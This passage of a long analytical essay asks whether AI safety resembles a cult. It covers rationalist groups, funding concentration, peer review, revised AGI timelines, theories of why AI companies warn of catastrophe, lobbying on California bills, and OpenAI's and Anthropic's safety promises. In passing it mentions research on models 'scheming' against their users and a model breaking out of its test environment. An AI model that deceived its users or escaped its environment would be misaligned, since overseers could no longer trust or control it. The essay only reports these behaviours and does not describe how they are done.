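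Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties got Brennan unusually frank answers, but they may also have softened the essay's account of the wider community. The essay can't show whether rationalists form such groups more often than, say, yoga enthusiasts in California, because nobody has counted either.

Brennan's account suggests which groups are at risk. Those that learned to program, wrote papers for general publication or built a giant dome in the desert tended to stay sane, while the dangerous ones talked for ten hours at a stretch about psychology and each other. At Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, were healthier than the ones that spent all day debugging each other's psychology. A researcher who measures how often a model lies has the kind of outside goal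 that Brennan considers protective. People who believe extinction is near but don't have the skills to work on it lack such a goal, and Brennan thinks they are the most likely to join any group that offers them a part in saving the world.

Fear of AI has also been linked to violence outside these groups. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house on April 10, 2026, police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama. Religion News Service reports that he faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder, and that his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

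PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the people who cheered were mostly outsiders, and quotes Instagram users asking where to contribute to bail. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words.

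### Leaders and funders

Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for a sect leader. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter story, with bringing them into the field. But Brennan says Yudkowsky has stayed out of community building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. The alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also not followed his advice to stop building advanced AI.

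Rationalists and effective altruists still defer to others a good deal. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, says of rationalists: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan notes that effective altruists also often defer to more experienced members, and that effective altruists themselves criticize the habit.

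The field depends more heavily on its funders. Since January 2024, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups that work on advanced AI. The newsletter *Closing the Gap* says that the foundation supplied about 60% of external funding for AI safety in 2024. The newsletter's figures, $50 to $63 million out of $110 to $130 million, imply a share between 38% and 57%, which is still large for one foundation.

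The people also overlap. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, previously worked at OpenAI and now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handle such ties in good faith, but an auditor in another industry would have trouble explaining them.

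Funders may also steer the science. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This resembles Elster's bank example. But Hendrycks made the criticism publicly while running a well-known organization in the field, and Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work.

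### The cost of leaving

A researcher who leaves AI safety can lose friends and housing as well as a job. Transformer reports that almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company, and that some live only with other researchers. Academics in other fields also marry each other, but a biologist who leaves the field doesn't usually have to find a new home.

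The community has a winter festival, the Secular Solstice, invented in 2011 by Raymond Arnold, who calls himself a sort of "village priest". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the December 2025 event, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall with a choir of 28. The lights went down one by one, and at the darkest point Arnold, the organizer, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." This is much better evidence of religious practice than a chant at an office party. But attendance is optional, and nobody has shown that anyone has lost a grant by missing it.

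The community also doesn't demand much belief. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. Torres has friends or contacts who work at DeepMind even though they reject the worldview that Torres attributes to its founders.

People do leave, and they go in opposite directions. Torres left the movement and now works on AI ethics and social justice. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Some of their former allies called this a betrayal and said it would make Epoch harder to fund. Coxon left a company to warn against it, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

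Most of these people had marketable skills. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who has known many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that whether people feel secure enough to push back or leave makes a major difference to how they fare. It is easier for a programmer to change his mind than for someone who is sleeping on a fellow believer's sofa because his family has cut him off.

### Disagreement

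People in AI safety often criticize the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts about what the field was trying to achieve. According to Transformer, their biggest complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. Seventeen experts aren't a representative sample, but senior members of a closed sect would be unlikely to give such answers for publication.

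Critics can still suffer for what they publish. Two researchers who attacked the methods of existential-risk studies in 2021 said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly because colleagues disagreed about whether it would cost them their funding. Even if no funder ever punishes anyone, a young researcher who knows that one foundation pays for much of the field may decide not to risk publishing criticism. On the other hand, the most detailed complaint about Coefficient Giving's influence appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

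Inside the AI companies, by contrast, the pressure seems to favor optimistic claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of its downsides. This counts against the comparison with an apocalyptic sect, which would be unlikely to make good news easier to publish.

### Outside review

The field does worst on outside review. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Joining the Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write academic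 papers, and they were too busy.

AI safety researchers have some reason to post papers before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Computer science reviewers also increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers before review, so the habit doesn't set AI safety apart from the rest of AI. It does have a downside, as researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

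*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of the central claim for any of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers with such a check could still be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

The zero is less damning than it looks because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so a new paper in any field will seldom cite a replication of itself. Navaie also did all the coding himself and did not score ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. His fuller study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, should give a more reliable number, but counting how many alignment results other teams confirm within two years of publication would be even more useful.

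Review matters more in AI safety because the researchers care so much about the answer. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, with studies from fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. It argues that a small, tight-knit group that already expects dangerous AI may read too much into a model's odd behavior, as the ape researchers did with gestures. The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for better experiments.

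### Failed predictions

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, reported that a small group near Chicago became more eager to win converts after the great flood it expected in December 1954 did not come. Psychologists long accepted this as the way sects react to failed prophecies. In 2025 Thomas Kelly, who had read Festinger's newly opened papers, argued that the account was largely untrue. According to Kelly, members had sought converts before the date, most soon gave up the belief, and the undercover observers had meddled in the group. If he is right, even members of a sect change their minds when a prophecy fails, so changing one's mind is weaker evidence of a scientific attitude than it used to seem.

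Forecasters' revisions to their dates are more informative. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and then moved its dates later as progress seemed slower than in the scenario. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

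In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved that date forward to the middle of 2028 and listed their reasons. METR had revised its measurements, new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the bar. He had assumed that an automated coder must complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's latest model had impressed him. At a steady rate of doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months:

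log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

So roughly a third of the year-and-a-half shift came from one man's impression of one model. But he published the change, so anyone who finds the model less impressive can undo that six-month adjustment.

By August, the group was criticizing its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers, and the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

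The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. That would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this revision, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group posted the update in a hurry, said that the modeling might contain errors, and asked for corrections.

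William Miller's followers also changed their date, from the spring of 1844 to October, but only after spring had passed, and they kept calculating from the Bible. The AI forecasters changed theirs before the deadline, for reasons that others can check, and replaced part of their method. But the November revision is weak because it rests largely on one METR estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. It also belongs to the same small network of friends and funders as the forecasters, so its agreement counts for less than an outsider's would.

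The forecasters moved their date closer, so they can be shown wrong sooner, whereas failed prophets often postpone theirs. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a slowdown would give them an excuse if they missed the date. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected superhuman AI within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The first of those deadlines falls in 2027.

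## Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

Critics who say that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies have to explain how a business gains by telling people that its product may kill them. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their products were deadly. Critics have offered three explanations. The warnings may advertise how powerful the product is, persuade governments and journalists that only its builders understand it, or lead to rules that keep competitors out. Critics often fail to distinguish between these explanations, although a company that wanted publicity would behave differently from one that wanted protection from competition.

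### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 to criticize academics and journalists who repeat companies' boasts as warnings. For example, a critic might read in a press release that an app can control people's minds, then write a book about the horrors of mind control. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow uses the idea against Meta. Doctorow says Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning technology that is supposedly irresistible at making people buy things. Investors who hear the same claim from a horrified critic may be just as keen to buy the shares.

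A company that says its model might overpower humanity is also saying that the model is extremely capable, which is more flattering than admitting that the model invents court cases. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes this point too in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he recalls John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He thinks this explains why people who build and fund AI warn about it, and he advises readers to watch their actions instead of their words.

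But a company can boast about its technology without frightening anyone. Nathalie Maréchal (2026) points out in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that when SpaceX, which also builds AI, sold shares to the public in June, much of its pitch depended on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. The technology's appeal to investors was that it would solve humanity's problems, not that it might kill people. Warnings in a prospectus wouldn't prove much about whether fear attracts investors either, since securities law makes companies list their risks. A researcher could isolate the effect of fear with a cheap experiment that showed some investors only the promise and others the promise with a warning.

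If warnings of catastrophe are advertising for AI companies, they have worked badly in politics. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". However, businesses that buy AI by subscription may not care what senators think of the seller.

Vinsel has since made a related complaint about his own colleagues. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he wrote in 2024 that researchers who denounce the injustices of technology often study whatever is newest and most hyped, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. His complaint would apply to a scholar who spends years studying the ideology of superintelligence but never studies software that denies people benefits.

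### The builders as the only experts

Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Most assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton had left Google three years earlier to speak more freely, so the presenter's awe didn't directly benefit any employer. But Ball is right that an interviewer who can't ask a follow-up question lets her guest control the discussion.

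In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies can use warnings of catastrophe to cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". When a company's safety team writes about preventing extinction, ordinary regulation looks trivial by comparison.

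O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows who had power at OpenAI. But the board had complained about Altman's candor, not extinction, so the episode is weak evidence of why he warned of extinction.

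The argument about expertise is better than that example. A chemist who designs a pesticide knows which insects it kills, but an ecologist is the better person to ask about its effect on a river. Similarly, an engineer at Anthropic is well placed to judge whether a model broke out of its test environment, but not whether hospitals could withstand a cyberattack or China would honor a treaty. An estimate of the chance of extinction depends on all of these questions. The objection applies as much to an engineer who says the risk is negligible as to Hubinger, who says it is above 10%.

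O'Sullivan wants citizens to decide, and says they can debate whether predictive policing should exist without understanding how to train a neural network. He is right about policing, because that debate is mostly about what people are willing to accept. But a citizens' assembly on superintelligence would also need to know how likely a model is to escape, and would have to ask a technical expert, preferably one with no financial stake in the company that built the model.

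### Rules that keep competitors out

Andreessen borrows his main argument from economists who study regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. He says the Baptists in AI are sincerely afraid: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers, in his account, are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few companies and shut out startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive.

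His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to end the problem of banks too big to fail. He says the same banks are now much larger. But several of them had grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, before Congress passed the law, so their size is weak evidence that they shaped the law to their advantage.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a more precise version of the argument when he objected to Dario Amodei's latest proposals. He said the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses with many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Suppose complying with a law costs any company $10 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend half of its revenue.

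Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small companies. If the law applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup would pay nothing, and no company would spend more than 2% of its revenue. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a hospital that adapts a large model has made a new model. The exemption has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's objection is therefore a better reason to check a bill's thresholds than to reject the bill without reading it.

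Companies could also form a cartel without any expensive rules. When the heads of the big companies called for a slower pace in September, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told them to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in the way "so you can form a cartel". The comparison is reasonable, because rivals that agreed to train new models less often would each save a lot of money without losing their place. The leader would benefit most. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest labs endorsed the slower pace within nine hours, including those that were not in the lead.

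### One diagnosis, opposite remedies

Maréchal and Andreessen would agree on very little, but both call their opponents a cult with rich backers that is trying to decide everyone else's future. Andreessen quotes a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and adds references to AI in brackets, so that the "purified world" after the disaster becomes a world of AI bans. Maréchal describes people who expect to upload their minds and merge with an all-knowing machine, and says they are using their power to replace democracy with rule by a few rich men.

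By a cult, Andreessen means people who want to stop AI, while Maréchal means people who want to build it as fast as possible. Her chief example is Elon Musk, and she says believers consider this speed "a moral imperative". Andreessen calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation", so by her description he is closer to a member of the cult than a critic of it.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Timnit Gebru's institute, argue that people who promise salvation from AI and people who predict doom both exaggerate software that produces plausible text. Andreessen starts from much the same premise, saying that AI is "a computer program like any other" and will no more come alive than a toaster. Bender and Hanna conclude that people should often refuse to use these products and that governments should protect workers, privacy and creative work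 from them, while Andreessen concludes that companies should build as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers for open-source models. Alan Jacobs remarked in his notes on Andreessen's essay that it compares AI to a toaster but describes it as an "infinitely compassionate" tutor when discussing its benefits.

O'Sullivan would give citizens' assemblies real power over uses such as facial recognition, and would put some computing resources under public or cooperative ownership. He also suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that treaties might limit the most dangerous research. Many people who warn about extinction also want these last two measures. Maréchal urges her readers to push back against the whole project. In an earlier essay, *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), she criticized colleagues who judge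 policy proposals without regard to the politics around them. Politics does affect who would enforce a safety law, but someone who looked only at the politics could never discover that an opponent had proposed a good law.

O'Sullivan and Andreessen have very different politics and reach the same conclusion, but that doesn't mean that each confirms the other, because they disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help the companies escape regulation, and Andreessen thinks the warnings help them obtain it. If critics can count both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of self-interest, nothing the companies do could show that the critics are wrong.

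### What the companies did about actual laws

The three explanations become testable once each is tied to particular conduct.

| Suppose companies warn in order to | They should then | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise | Warn loudly and oppose laws that delay sales | Supporting a law that would delay their own models |
| Be the only experts | Accept laws under which they judge themselves | Supporting outside inspectors with real power |
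| Keep out competitors | Support costly rules that small companies must also obey | Opposing costly rules, or exempting small companies |

The first serious test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down, and the attorney general could have sued those that failed to comply. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that powerful models should need a license, and had signed a statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for it to be weakened, got some of the changes it wanted, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported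 it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models.

This counts against Andreessen's theory. Most of the largest companies opposed a law whose threshold spared nearly all startups, and so did his own firm, which invests in startups. OpenAI's conduct fits the advertising explanation more simply, since the company had warned of disaster in general and then opposed a particular law. A defender of Andreessen's theory could reply that OpenAI wanted a federal license instead, which would have protected it better, and that is possible.

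A year later California enacted SB 53, a milder law. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. The heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the law, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little change from it but made its rivals publish them too. Anthropic may have acted out of self-interest, but those rivals were some of the richest companies in the world, not the startups that Andreessen worries about.

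The companies' leaders have also spent money on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman's spending doesn't fit Andreessen's "bootlegger" label, which describes people who stand to profit from new restrictions. VandeHei and Allen report that in November 2026 Brockman and Altman wrote a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. The fund's next spending would help show which of these positions OpenAI's leaders hold.

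Anthropic is harder to classify. In June, Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why his company had until then asked mainly for modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. He wrote that these were not enough, but "have felt like all that was possible." The export limits fit the third explanation best, because they hold back Chinese competitors. But someone who sincerely dreaded a dictatorship having superintelligence would want them too. Andreessen also wants to beat China, though he does not fear superintelligence.

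In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A private draft is better evidence of what a company wants than a public essay, because the company didn't write it to impress the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates gave several reasons for calling it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, so a company might have been able to choose a lenient evaluator. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and much of the evidence would have been in the company's own files. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

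The draft fits O'Sullivan's explanation better than Andreessen's. It would have left much of the judging to the companies and the people they picked, whereas a company trying to crush startups would have wanted licenses and strict approvals. But a lobbyist who sincerely feared catastrophe might also have written a weak bill, because a strong one couldn't pass. Republicans controlled Congress, and Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they had done little about AI while President Trump dismissed calls for regulation.

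By the end of November, voters had given Democrats both houses of Congress, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. VandeHei and Allen add that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. These proposals go well beyond the October draft, at least on paper, and each of the three explanations is hard to reconcile with some part of them. A seller who only wanted publicity wouldn't volunteer for a delay of up to 90 days, and guardians who wanted to keep their authority wouldn't invite the government to overrule them.

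Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" the same day, and his theory explains it best, since a law with all five elements would be expensive to obey. But Amodei calls it "frontier AI legislation", which suggests that it would spare most small developers. If Anthropic wanted to capture the regulators, it doesn't seem to be succeeding yet. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative *National Review* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Amodei also rejects a general pause, which would hurt his business far more than a wait between models.

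A cynic could also reply that, with Democrats about to take over Congress, some law may be coming whatever Anthropic wants, and a company that expects a strict law benefits from proposing a tolerable one first. The new Congress will make this easier to judge. If Anthropic supports a real bill that gives the government power to block its models, the cynical reading will be much less convincing. If it asks again for the courtroom test from its October draft, the critics will have been right to trust the draft over the essay.

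### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

All three explanations concern companies, so they can't explain where the idea came from. People were giving the warning long before there were companies to profit from it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that before we start a machine we can't interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Stephen Hawking, whom Ball mentions among the later prophets, had no AI company.

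It might still explain why the idea spread. Like Gebru, O'Sullivan points to the money behind the idea, which explains the number of conferences and institutes much better than it explains Wiener's views.

Some people have given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he believed that this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. He didn't know that the company would later let him keep them. Coxon gave up shares as well. Resigning can bring fame, and a few people have built careers on it, but people who expect to lose their shares have little financial reason to promote a former employer's product.

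Calls to stop building advanced AI are even harder to explain as marketing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to prevent anyone from building it. That would make the most valuable part of AI companies' business illegal. Companies may still profit from the fear without meeting the demand, and Andreessen says that sincere reformers end up as "cover" in this way. But in that case the companies are using the warning for their own gain, not Yudkowsky and Soares's.

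Employees fall in between. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares, and a coordinated slowdown could either lower the value of those shares or protect it by keeping new competitors out. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Their motives are clearer, because someone who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to want that.

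Andreessen argues that some of the Baptists are secretly bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them. In his view, anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one. The same standard would discredit cancer researchers, who are paid to study cancer. It would also rule out Andreessen, since, as Jacobs noted, he gets richer the more AI succeeds, and much richer than a researcher on a nonprofit's salary. It would rule out Sacks too, who made his career as a venture capitalist. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave hardly anyone on either side.

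### How a sincere belief can also pay

Andreessen treats the believers and the profiteers as different people, but Ball suggests that they may be the same, since the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Ball's explanation is more plausible than a conspiracy, which thousands of employees would have to keep secret.

Selection would also produce executives who are both frightened and rich. Suppose that a hundred engineers hold different views about how powerful AI will become. Those who think it will amount to a better search engine have little reason to fear it or to bet their careers on it. Those who think it will transform the world are more likely both to start companies and to worry about the result. An observer who later meets only the founders will find that most of them give warnings. Because belief in AI's power led to both the companies and the fear, this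 pattern can arise even if the warnings are sincere and earn no one any money.

Money can then influence what people who fear AI decide to do. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's good practices lead its rivals to improve, and says that this works better for the company in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His theory may be true, and good practices do sometimes spread between companies. But a man who fears AI can use it to conclude that he should build the best one, and most people would check such a convenient conclusion less carefully. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but the people making that judgment would have billions of dollars at stake.

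Self-interest could easily influence the kinds of claims on which people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include leading builders and critics of AI. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and from claims about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

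The study makes no claim about anyone's motives. But nobody can check a forecast about 2030 yet, so a person can lean toward the convenient answer without noticing a fact that contradicts it. This applies to an executive who owns shares whose value depends on AI being powerful, and to an investor whose startups depend on AI being harmless. A warning is more credible when it comes from someone who would be better off if it were false, such as an employee with unsold shares who says his company should stop.

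## What do AI companies mean by safety, and do their promises bind them?

The best way to test the claim that AI companies are insincere about safety is to look at what they did when keeping a promise went against their interests. It helps to know first what they mean by "safety".

### OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of the 424 articles on the company's website, only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times in the articles, and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most often announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text.

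OpenAI's researchers used the word more often when writing for academics. It appeared in 31 of 180 papers and reports, or 17%. Two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

The company's use of "safety" also changed. In 2019 the word often referred to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which programs learn to do a task without hitting things. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases such as "safety risk" and "safety security committee", and by mid-2025 in "safety check" and "safety testing". Safety had changed from a research problem into something closer to compliance work. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this shift favors employees who handle technical and legal risk, and pushes aside social scientists and the communities that AI affects.

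Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to protect a reputation without letting it constrain decisions. OpenAI is an odd example because it hardly ever mentions ethics, so they must mean that "safety" now serves the purpose that "ethics" serves elsewhere. They may be right, but counting words can't show it, because talk is ethics-washing only if the company's conduct doesn't match it. They ask other researchers to compare the statements with technical practice.

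The counts also aren't adjusted for word meaning or the amount of text. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mainly because reinforcement learning researchers use the word for the rule a program follows to choose its next action. Some of the growth in "safety" after 2022 may reflect longer or more numerous articles, though that wouldn't explain why "ethics" was so rare in the same years. A more serious problem is that an article about reducing racial bias in an image generator adds nothing to the count for "ethics" if it uses "bias" and "fairness" instead. The study covers only one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI is unusual.

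### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is processing power, which every team at an AI company wants more of.

The promise was most expensive at the beginning, because it referred to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose the company's computing power tripled every year. The promised amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year, and less than 1% after three:

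20% / 3 ≈ 6.7%, and 20% / 27 ≈ 0.7%

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The promise was also ambiguous, since 20% over four years could mean 5% a year. The sources were anonymous, but OpenAI could have refuted them by publishing the team's share of compute, and on the available evidence it broke the promise.

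OpenAI's mission statement is harder to judge. The founders wrote in 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its tax return for 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit still used that phrase and said it was building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its tax return for 2024, it dropped both that phrase and the word "safely", and described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

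The deletion of the phrase about money matters more than the deletion of "safely", which critics noticed. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, had used the shorter wording since 2018, and its next sentence promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The phrase about money described an actual constraint that OpenAI was giving up. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the old cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept formal control.

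In the Charter, OpenAI also pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A typical trigger, according to the Charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, Anthropic may already qualify. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and whether its values are good enough, and it could say that it is just as close itself. So nobody can prove that OpenAI has broken the pledge by continuing to compete.

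A company that wanted to keep such a pledge might also worry about antitrust law. Felstead explains that agreements between rivals to limit output can violate American antitrust rules, and that even a small risk of prosecution may discourage companies from cooperating on safety. Competitors might get into legal trouble for agreeing to stop selling new models, but probably not for helping each other find dangerous flaws in their models.

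### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company ranked models by "AI Safety Levels" and said which safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

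Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, from which the following changes come.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
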